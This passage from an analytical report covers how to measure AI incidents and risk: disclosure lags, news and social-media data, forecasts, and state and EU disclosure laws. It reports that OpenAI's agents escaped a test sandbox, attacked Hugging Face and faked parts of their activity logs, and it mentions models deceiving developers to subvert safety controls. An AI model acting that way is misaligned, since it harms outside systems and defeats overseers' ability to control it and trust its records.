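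The two main collections would also put Anthropic's cases in different months. AIID editors use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, and otherwise the date harm first occurred. They use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report only if they can establish neither. The AIID would therefore count an April breach in April, even if editors added it in August. The OECD's software works from recent news and would normally pick up the same breach at the end of July. An analyst who compares the two lists month by month would miss the match, and the capture-recapture estimate would be too high.

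The query to the outside chatbot may not qualify for the AIID unless someone shows that it caused harm or nearly did. It is still important to anyone monitoring whether companies can contain their agents.

### Correcting for incidents that are not public yet

Because incidents take time to become public, recent months always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. Epidemiologists and insurers have the same problem with infections and claims, and they correct for it by comparing monthly counts taken the same length of time after each month. In the invented example below, 20 incidents happen every month, and all of them become public within four months.

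| Month of the event | Known after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 8 | 12 | 16 | – |
| Third | 8 | 12 | – | – |
| Fourth | 8 | – | – | – |

The latest count for each month falls from 20 to 16, 12 and 8, and a chart of these numbers would suggest that incidents had dropped by 60%. But the earlier rows show how counts grow. They rise by a factor of 1.5 between the first and second months, then by 1.33 and 1.25. Multiplying the 8 known incidents of the fourth month by all three factors gives 20, the true number. In general,

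$$\text{estimated incidents} = \frac{\text{incidents known so far}}{F(d)}$$

where $F(d)$ is the share of eventually disclosed incidents that become public within a delay $d$. Here $F$ is 40% after one month.

Estimating $F$ from the delays of all known incidents makes disclosure look faster than it is. An incident that happened last month can only be in the data if it became public within a month; incidents with longer delays are still missing. Comparing only months that have reached the same age, as in the table, avoids this bias. This comparison requires either dated snapshots of the database or, for each incident, the date of the event and the date it became public.

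Analysts can estimate these factors reasonably well from hundreds of incidents a year, but there are far too few cases of AI agents reaching outside systems for a reliable estimate. Two of the four cases in the disclosure table became public within a week, which puts $F$ at 50%, with a standard 95% interval of 7% to 93%. If one such case from last week is public today, the corrected total is two, but it could be anywhere from about one to about 15 across the interval for $F$.

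Even this range is too narrow. It treats the four delays as a random sample, but one disclosure can prompt other companies to search their own logs, so several old cases can come out together. It also assumes that future cases will come out as quickly as past ones did. New reporting duties could shorten the delays, and a corrected count would then be too high until analysts had collected enough new cases to re-estimate $F$. Fear of lawsuits could lengthen the delays, which would make the corrected count too low.

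A month can also look quiet because data collection failed. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database*, which finds cyberattacks partly through a global news database called GDELT, is missing an estimated 40 to 60 records for June 2025 because GDELT was down from 14 June to 1 July. A delay correction would estimate this gap wrongly, since it is only valid if missing records arrive on the usual schedule. It also can't account for incidents that nobody ever discloses, because they never enter the table.

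## News, social media and forecasts as data

Editors and software search the news for cases of harm, but analysts can also use the coverage itself as data. They can count articles about AI, follow arguments on social media, and record how forecasters change their predictions. Most of this material appears within a day, and some of it is available nowhere else. Because it records what people say about AI, a change in the data doesn't necessarily reflect a change in AI.

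### What public discussion can show

Article and post counts most directly measure attention, which a government can use to judge whether the public is likely to demand new rules. Reporters also publish leaks about unreleased models, departing employees sometimes explain why they left, and companies announce what their systems can do. Coordinated manipulation also leaves traces, such as hundreds of new accounts posting the same message within minutes.

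Departures, like incidents, should be measured as a rate. If a safety team doubles in size and twice as many people leave each year, the departure rate hasn't changed.

A company's claim about a new ability is modest evidence that the ability is real. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rumoured ability is real. The company would announce it 90% of the time if it were real, and 30% of the time if staff had misjudged or exaggerated a result. An announcement then raises the chance to 43%. Two hundred articles that repeat the announcement leave it at 43%, and moving it much further takes a test. Good reports that share a source also count as one piece of evidence, as when several Indian outlets and a German website covered METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

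Attention to a risk can also grow much faster or slower than the risk itself. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) counts English-language news items from January 2016 to June 2026 that mention data centres and water use. It treats the rising counts as only a rough guide to media attention, because the news archive may have changed its source categories and nobody checked whether each item was relevant. An analyst would need meter readings to learn how much water the sites used.

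### From an article to a number

Two free databases let researchers count news articles worldwide. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, adds articles every 15 minutes. Media Cloud, which a non-profit runs with two American universities, is slower but better documented. Media Cloud's software checks the feeds in which about 26,000 active news sites list their new articles, according to *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026). A story becomes searchable roughly a day after publication.

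An archive's choice of sites matters a great deal. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compared the two large free archives for the first half of 2023. Each had around 100 million articles, but they shared only 5.4% of their web domains. The real overlap may be larger, because the lists of top sites keep the prefix "www." for one archive and drop it for the other, and comparing the names as written would miss those matches. Common Crawl News also contained over 92,000 pages from the shoe company Nike.

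GDELT machine-translates articles from 65 languages into English, covering 98.4% of its non-English material, according to the GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*. Media Cloud leaves articles in the original language, so users have to write a separate query for each language. It also doesn't properly support searches in languages with logographic writing, such as Chinese, which is a serious gap for anyone following Chinese AI developers.

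GDELT's software then turns sentences into events by identifying an actor, a target and an action from a fixed list. "Regulators accused the company of hiding an accident" would become a regulator, an accusation and a company. The list was designed for political conflict and diplomacy, and has no obvious category for an AI agent breaking into a server. A keyword search is usually a better way to find AI stories, but keywords go out of date quickly. A search for "artificial intelligence" has missed some American government announcements since federal departments began to write "super intelligence" instead.

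Many news articles are copies of one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand* (2026), a study of news about Lebanon, removed articles with the same URL, then those whose titles matched, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. GDELT returns at most 250 articles per query, so the study also had to split busy days into periods as short as six hours. Removing copies is right for counting events but may be wrong for measuring attention, because a story that 300 newspapers reprint reaches more readers than a story in one.

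Finally, analysts divide by the total:

$$\text{share of coverage} = \frac{\text{stories that match the query}}{\text{all stories from the same sources on the same day}}$$

This corrects for a database that grows or shrinks evenly. Media Cloud's daily volume has fallen since 2022, and Bermejo and colleagues aren't sure why. Publishers may be blocking automated collection because of AI companies, or fewer publishers may offer feeds.

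The measured share of stories about AI will also be wrong if the missing sites cover AI more or less often than the rest. Suppose technology sites publish 1,000 stories a day, 300 of them about AI, and other sites publish 9,000, 100 of them about AI. The share is 4%. If half of the technology sites block the collector, the measured share drops to 2.6%, even though the sites are still publishing the same stories. Analysts can avoid most of this problem by using a fixed panel of sites and checking it for interruptions.

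### How often the databases are right

*Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) tested GDELT's records of protests. Of 431,549 records, 344,481 had working links. Filtering these by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 apparent protests. A classifier accepted only 49.5% of them as real, which roughly agreed with a manual check of 1,000 records. The paper concludes that 21% of the working links led to a true protest, although its counts give about 16%.

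In a comparison of GDELT with a hand-made list of Latin American protests, the average correlation between the two series was 0.22. The correlation was higher for weekly and monthly totals and during surges in protests, such as the one in Venezuela in early 2014. GDELT is therefore more useful for spotting large waves of events than for following small daily changes.

*Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) reports a later test with a similar result. Three researchers compared 1,200 records from 2021 with the original articles. The participants and type of event were right in about 56% of the English records and 53% of the others, with incomplete entries counted as correct. Up to 20% of the records in a separate American sample were duplicates.

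Errors of this kind distort counts more when the event is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles describe an AI accident, software that finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 298 articles. If the true number doubles to 200, it will flag 396, an increase of only 33%. Anyone who counts rare events in the news needs people to read at least a sample of the flagged articles.

GDELT's processing software isn't public, so outsiders can't find the causes of its mistakes. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, wrote a substitute from the published documentation and ran it on 193,550 English articles. The two programs agreed fairly well on tone, the balance of positive and negative words. Their agreement on the names of organisations was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is discouraging for analysts who want to track coverage of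 particular AI companies. The disagreement doesn't show which program was wrong, and some articles may have changed since GDELT processed them.

Old articles are also hard to check. Klimin tried 577,221 links and obtained usable text from a third of them. The share ranged from 27% for 2020 to 43% for 2025. Anyone who may have to defend article counts later should save the text on the day they count the articles, where copyright allows.

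GDELT's outage in June 2025 left 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files missing, and the University of Maryland's cyberattack database lost dozens of records as a result. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt part of the missing data from web archives, recovering about 14% of the expected volume. That is enough to study what newspapers wrote in those weeks, but not to measure how much they wrote. Charts should therefore leave the period blank rather than show it as zero.

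### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share from surveillance reports about two weeks late, so Google's figure was a nowcast. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Alarming news stories in the winter of 2012–13, which may have led healthy people to search for flu, can't explain an error that lasted two years.

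Part of the trouble came from the original design. Google chose the 45 search terms, out of 50 million, that best fitted 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some will fit by chance or because they follow the seasons. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. Lazer and colleagues call this mistake "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace ordinary measurement rather than supplement it.

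The search engine had also changed. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably increased searches about flu even when cases did not rise. Neither Google's engineers, who were improving a commercial service, nor its users had any reason to keep the data comparable over time.

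Lazer and colleagues showed that a simple fix for Flu Trends was to combine it with the CDC's own delayed figures. Projecting the CDC figures forward gave an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. The searches therefore added information, but they reduced the error by only 25% compared with the CDC projection alone.

Google revised the model in 2013, began including CDC data in 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. Three researchers who track flu through Twitter objected that the paper might discredit better projects, and Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in *Twitter* (2014) that these problems are not inherent to big data. Later work such as *Learning from pandemics* (2021) collects news counts as their own data series for disease nowcasts, so researchers can examine media attention separately from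 illness.

AI monitors can make the same correction only where they have official figures like the CDC's. They could correct a nowcast of business adoption of AI, based on searches or news, against the Census survey every two weeks. No official series exists for attempted misuse or dangerous abilities, so a proxy for those could drift for years before anyone noticed. Search data are probably drifting already, because people now ask chatbots many of their questions.

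### Who can still collect social media posts

Researchers could once download posts from most large platforms at little or no cost. Twitter, now X, used to give academics up to 10 million posts a month free. In the first half of 2023 it moved to paid plans, one of which cost $5,000 a month for a million posts. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 posts a day would cost about $15,000 a month. X has changed its plans more than once since then, which makes long-term data collection hard to budget for. Its November 2024 terms also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day beyond the permitted volume.

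*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes an archive that gave researchers free access to Reddit's history. In 2023 Reddit restricted that archive to the site's moderators and began charging commercial users $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Non-commercial users can still make a limited number of requests for free.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that newsrooms and researchers used to see which Facebook posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more kinds of public post and includes view counts. But only researchers at academic and non-profit institutions can apply, which excludes most newsrooms. Those researchers have to do most of their analysis in an environment that Meta controls.

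Bluesky is the main exception because it publishes a live stream of all public posts that anyone can read without payment or permission. It has far fewer users than X, and many of them joined because they disliked X, so a change of mood there may not extend to other people. It is still useful for testing methods and for following what the AI researchers who post there are discussing.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, but need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" before they can get internal data. To be approved, according to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them,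 and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Forecasting companies and most government monitoring teams wouldn't qualify.

*Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, says approved researchers should receive descriptions of the data's structure and logs of changes along with the data, through a programming interface or a secure environment. Change logs would have let outsiders see when Google altered its search engine.

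So far, the EU's data-access procedure has produced little data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's faulty research interface didn't return, and for internal material such as reported posts and moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request 114 days later.

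The application failed on five of seven points. The regulator found that the team hadn't proved its status as researchers, its independence from commercial interests or its data security, and hadn't justified the data and periods it wanted or explained what it would publish. The team failed the first point because it submitted documents in a language that isn't official in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating a request as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

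By 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data and none had obtained any, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Access to public data depends heavily on the company. According to conference notes on snurb.info, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, though some of the tracking relies on researchers who chose to report their own results. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines what the decision means for researchers.

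Data requests under Article 40 could support a careful study of how AI-made content spreads, but they are much too slow to supply a continuous indicator unless a regulator approves one long-running request with regular deliveries.

### Bots and machine-written text

A small group with automated accounts can greatly inflate a count of posts. Suppose 8,000 people on a platform write 10,000 posts a day about the dangers of AI. Someone then runs 500 accounts that each post about the subject 40 times a day. The number of posts triples to 30,000, while the number of accounts discussing the subject rises by only about 6%. Counting accounts is therefore safer than counting posts, although the operator can inflate that count too by creating more accounts.

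Language models have weakened the older defences. Copied messages used to be easy to find because they were identical, but a model can word every message differently at almost no cost. It can also rewrite a news story for dozens of websites, and the duplicate checks above would count each version as a new article. Machine-generated text may account for some of the growth in writing about AI.

Bot-detection software makes errors. If 2% of accounts are automated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of real people, only 27% of the accounts it flags are bots. Deleting every flagged account would remove mostly real users, perhaps those who post most about AI. It is better to publish the count with and without the suspected accounts. The suspected accounts are also worth tracking over time, since a rise in coordinated machine-written posts is itself a harm from AI.

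### Forecasts as a data stream

A forecast expresses what someone knows as a probability, and a series of forecasts shows how informed people react to news. The figures below for Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, are from 26 July 2026. The others come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports the institute's April and May survey of its expert panel and was published in June. *Superforecasters* are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

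| Source | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| The institute's superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| The institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from how the questions are worded. The weaker Metaculus question is about a single system that can pass several tests, including playing an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car. The institute's panel considered a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The panel's dates also assume that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. The panel's median probability for that was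 80%, so a conditional median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance by that year.

Metaculus forecasters can change their predictions at any time, and the site gives more weight to recent ones. But the number of forecasters shown for a question includes people who last visited years ago. After a big announcement, the displayed forecast date may move because a few dozen enthusiasts updated their predictions. The panel's membership is more stable and its questions are more detailed, but its answers are at least a month or two old when published, which is a long time at the present pace of AI development.

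Prediction markets are faster still. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of roughly 30%. In a quiet market, a small amount of money can move the price. If traders are offering only $2,000 worth of contracts at prices between 30 and 60 cents, one person with $2,000 can double the apparent probability. Long-term contracts also sell at a discount, because money tied up in them earns no interest on many exchanges. At an interest rate of 4%, a contract that pays out in five years and has a 50% chance of paying $1 is worth only 41 cents now. Markets are most informative for heavily traded questions that close within months, such as the release date of a model. Employees with inside knowledge may trade on these questions, which is unfair to other traders but makes the price a better warning.

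Forecasters are *calibrated* if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Out of 20 such events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 10 and 18 happen, so a year of AI questions can reveal only large errors.

Forecasters have made large errors in predicting AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) finds that the median expert on its current panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

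Readers can reasonably adjust the panel's benchmark forecasts upwards. The same adjustment is harder to justify for its general AI dates, because models can do very well on benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary work, as Epoch AI's small test of its own tasks showed. The size of the panel's errors may be more useful than its forecasts. If results keep exceeding the range that experts thought likely, progress is faster than the assumptions behind current policy allow for.

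### Preprints and job advertisements

Researchers post most AI papers online as *preprints*, before peer review, and anyone can count them by topic or read about new methods in them. The data in a preprint may be weeks or years old. Klimin downloaded articles on 8 and 9 October 2026 and posted the comparison with GDELT the same month, while El Ouadi and Beskow's paper, also from October 2026, uses data from early 2023. Preprints are a good source on academic research but a poor one on frontier developers, which keep many of their methods secret. If a company publishes fewer papers, its research may have become more valuable. Paper counts from before and after late 2025 are not directly comparable, because the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers without peer review at that time. It was receiving too many written with AI.

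Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before it announces them. A developer that recruits power engineers in a new region may be preparing to build there, and one that advertises for biosecurity specialists probably expects to need them for its models. The wording of an individual advertisement is usually more informative than the number of advertisements. One advertisement may cover ten vacancies or none, since companies leave old ones online and repost others. A fall in the number could mean that the company is short of money, or that AI is doing work it used to hire people for.

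## What disclosure law and commercial data sellers make available

Developers can stop publishing papers, loss curves or job advertisements at any time. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some developers to report to the authorities, and commercial firms sell other data to anyone who can pay. But much of the information required by law goes only to officials, so the public can learn very little even when a company complies fully. The table sorts data by who may see it and gives an example for each level of access.

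| Level | Example | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety frameworks that developers post under California law | Anyone |
| Paid | Satellite images sharp enough to count cooling fans | Customers, within the limits of the licence |
| Confidential to government | Summaries of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | California officials with a specific need to know |
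| Inside the company | Records of which team used which chips, and for what | Staff, and any outsiders the company invites |

A lawsuit can make public what a company has told only investigators. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told state investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the public record covered at most a third of the cases the company knew about. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the number given to investigators is also higher than outside researchers had found.

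No court has tested these claims, and a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent successfully attacking anyone. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If so, other developers probably have unpublished cases too.

### What California's SB 53 makes public

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

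Every frontier developer must post a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the model's types of output and its intended uses. Large developers must also describe how they assess catastrophic risk and whether an independent third party reviewed that work, according to CalMatters (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

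Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Anyone who saves each version can see when a company weakens a promise, and outsiders can compare the promises with what the company does. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

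The law doesn't require developers to publish a model's training compute, which forecasters of AI progress would particularly like to know.

### What goes only to the state

Frontier developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts: unauthorised access to model weights or a loss of control, if death or injury results; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

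Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the report form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

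Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law, as quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, requires these every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. AI research automation happens in internal use, so these summaries could be among the most valuable documents the state holds. But if companies choose different schedules, even officials will find it hard to compare companies at a given date.

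Incident reports, risk summaries and employee disclosures are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The state may pass incident reports and employee disclosures to lawmakers, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES posts similar documents on its *Reports to the Legislature* page, so this report may appear there too.

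This report will be slow, since an incident in February 2027 might not appear until January 2028. Officials must review every report from a developer but may choose which reports from the public to review, so the total will depend partly on how many public reports they review. They must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are only a few large developers, even an anonymous description may identify the company, which gives officials a reason to keep it vague.

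The law could also cause a break in the data series. Cal OES may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a developer that follows that rule then counts as complying with California's. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state's count could fall because companies had started reporting to the federal government instead.

### The first year of SB 53

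The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state lawmakers on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test, which resembles the deception the law covers. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception. A broader reading of the law might therefore have made the attack reportable, if the attack also showed a materially higher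 catastrophic risk. Cal OES didn't read the law that way, so a low number in its first yearly report will be weak evidence of how often agents escaped from tests.

The compute threshold may create another gap, because Jared Kaplan's figures put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below it. If the law's method of counting compute gives the same result, those models are not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic would not have to file incident reports about them, although the law encourages it to. Better training methods could put more models below the threshold even as their abilities grow.

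*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a critical first step. The law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving officials some power to check their claims. Its main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, its first year was disappointing, because the most informative facts about OpenAI's agents came from voluntary reports and the attorney general's investigation.

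The Carnegie report recommends that the government have better testing capacity and enough information about serious incidents. It also points out that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. Several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic and Cal OES, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

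In August OpenAI asked for a broader law, under which developers would monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that go further, including independent testing at every stage of development and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

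The proposed deadline for reporting critical incidents is 48 hours, down from 15 days. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That figure would be an excellent indicator of AI research automation if it were public, but much less useful to forecasters if only the state received it. These proposals are not yet law. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on full incident reporting.

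### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that disclosure forms don't cover. SB 53 bans retaliation against those who report safety risks, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and lets whistleblowers who win in court recover their legal fees. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

The whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices a problem may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees.

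Changes in the number of disclosures will be hard to interpret. An increase could mean more danger, or that more people qualified for protection and felt safe enough to speak. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, and a company that succeeded in doing this would have fewer disclosures. Disclosures are therefore more useful as leads to investigate than as a measure of how risk changes over time.

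### New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House

| Regime | What companies report | To whom | How fast | What an outside forecaster sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical incidents, internal-use risk | Cal OES | 15 days (24 hours if life is in danger); about quarterly for risk | Frameworks, transparency reports, a yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | DIGIT, a state office | 72 hours (24 if life is in danger); quarterly for risk | Frameworks, transparency reports, a yearly report |
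| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | State authorities and auditors | Yearly for audits, from 2028 | Frameworks, and whatever the audits make public |
| EU AI Act | Large models, serious incidents, documents on request | European Commission | Two weeks for large models; 2 to 15 days for incidents under a voluntary code | Training-data summaries, a list of high-risk models |
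| White House accord | No binding duty | – | – | Whatever companies choose to publish |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that make this a reasonable belief, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the act also adopts some of California's key definitions, so the faster deadline may apply to a set of incidents as narrow as California's. Companies register with DIGIT, an office of the state's Department of Financial Services, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026.

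Reporting deadlines in both states depend on when the company notices the incident. OpenAI linked the July attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. If the attack had been reportable and both laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July and to California by 4 August. In some cases, better monitoring inside a company could therefore shorten the delay by more than New York's faster deadline would.

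New York's risk summaries should be easier to compare than California's because state guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains that anyone can report a suspected incident and that companies must renew their disclosure statement at least every two years. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will publish yearly reports, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of the governor's announcement. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help review the frameworks.

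Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as similar to the other two laws but with independent audits of safety compliance. A detailed public audit report would be far more useful to a forecaster than a certificate that an audit took place.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so the Act could cover many models that SB 53 misses. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a large training run before it finishes, which would make these notices a leading indicator.

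Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Most of this information stays confidential. The public gets a summary of each model's training data and a list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must keep up to date. The list can show how many such models there are, but not how much compute each one used.

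The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. KPBS notes that it is nonbinding. Auditors and board committees normally report to the company, so the accord might improve safety without giving outside forecasters any new data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much AI companies disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds a model (including data, labour and compute), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company earns the point for disclosing something, even if the information is alarming.

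The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index. Scores were low for data sources, compute and the effects of models after release, but companies usually explain how to get access to a model. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's researchers, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition regularly produce incident reports.

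Part of the 18-point fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Some of these cover areas where companies scored low. The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI received only 14 points.

Suppose that nine companies appear in both editions and their average drops from 58 to 48, while four newcomers average 22. The overall average then falls 18 points, to 40, but the returning companies' average falls only 10, and harder questions could explain some of that. Measuring a real decline would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years. The 18-point fall is best treated as a break in the series, although companies' growing secrecy about training compute suggests that some of the decline is real.

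The 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the law. If a later edition keeps the same indicators, it could show whether companies disclose more on the subjects the law covers. An increase in disclosure on only those subjects would be better evidence that the law made a difference than a rise in the total score.

### What money can buy

Commercial data can fill some gaps that disclosure laws leave. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells detailed models of data-centre capacity and chip production. Sellers of such models often negotiate prices with each customer instead of publishing them, so a small research group may have to ask to find out whether it can afford one.

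Satellite images have clearer prices. Monitoring 100 sites every month would take 1,200 images a year. Within the Federation of American Scientists' price range, that would cost $360,000 at $300 an image and $3.6 million at $3,000. Photographing the ten fastest-changing sites monthly and the rest quarterly would take 480 images a year and cut the cost by 60%.

Shipment records are cheaper to collect because customs offices already have them. Companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius buy or request these records, clean them and sell access. In the United States, the public records cover cargo that arrives by ship. The two companies sued for aircraft records, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2020. The lack of aircraft records is a serious gap for monitoring AI, because expensive, urgently needed chips often travel by air. Importers can also ask US customs to keep their names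 out of the public data.

Licences usually let customers use the data internally and publish conclusions, but restrict republication of the raw material. A reader may learn that a site has 210 cooling units but can't see the image to count them. If the researcher published the image's date, satellite and catalogue number, another researcher could buy the same image. Readers could at least check the arithmetic if the researcher also published the measurements and the formula.

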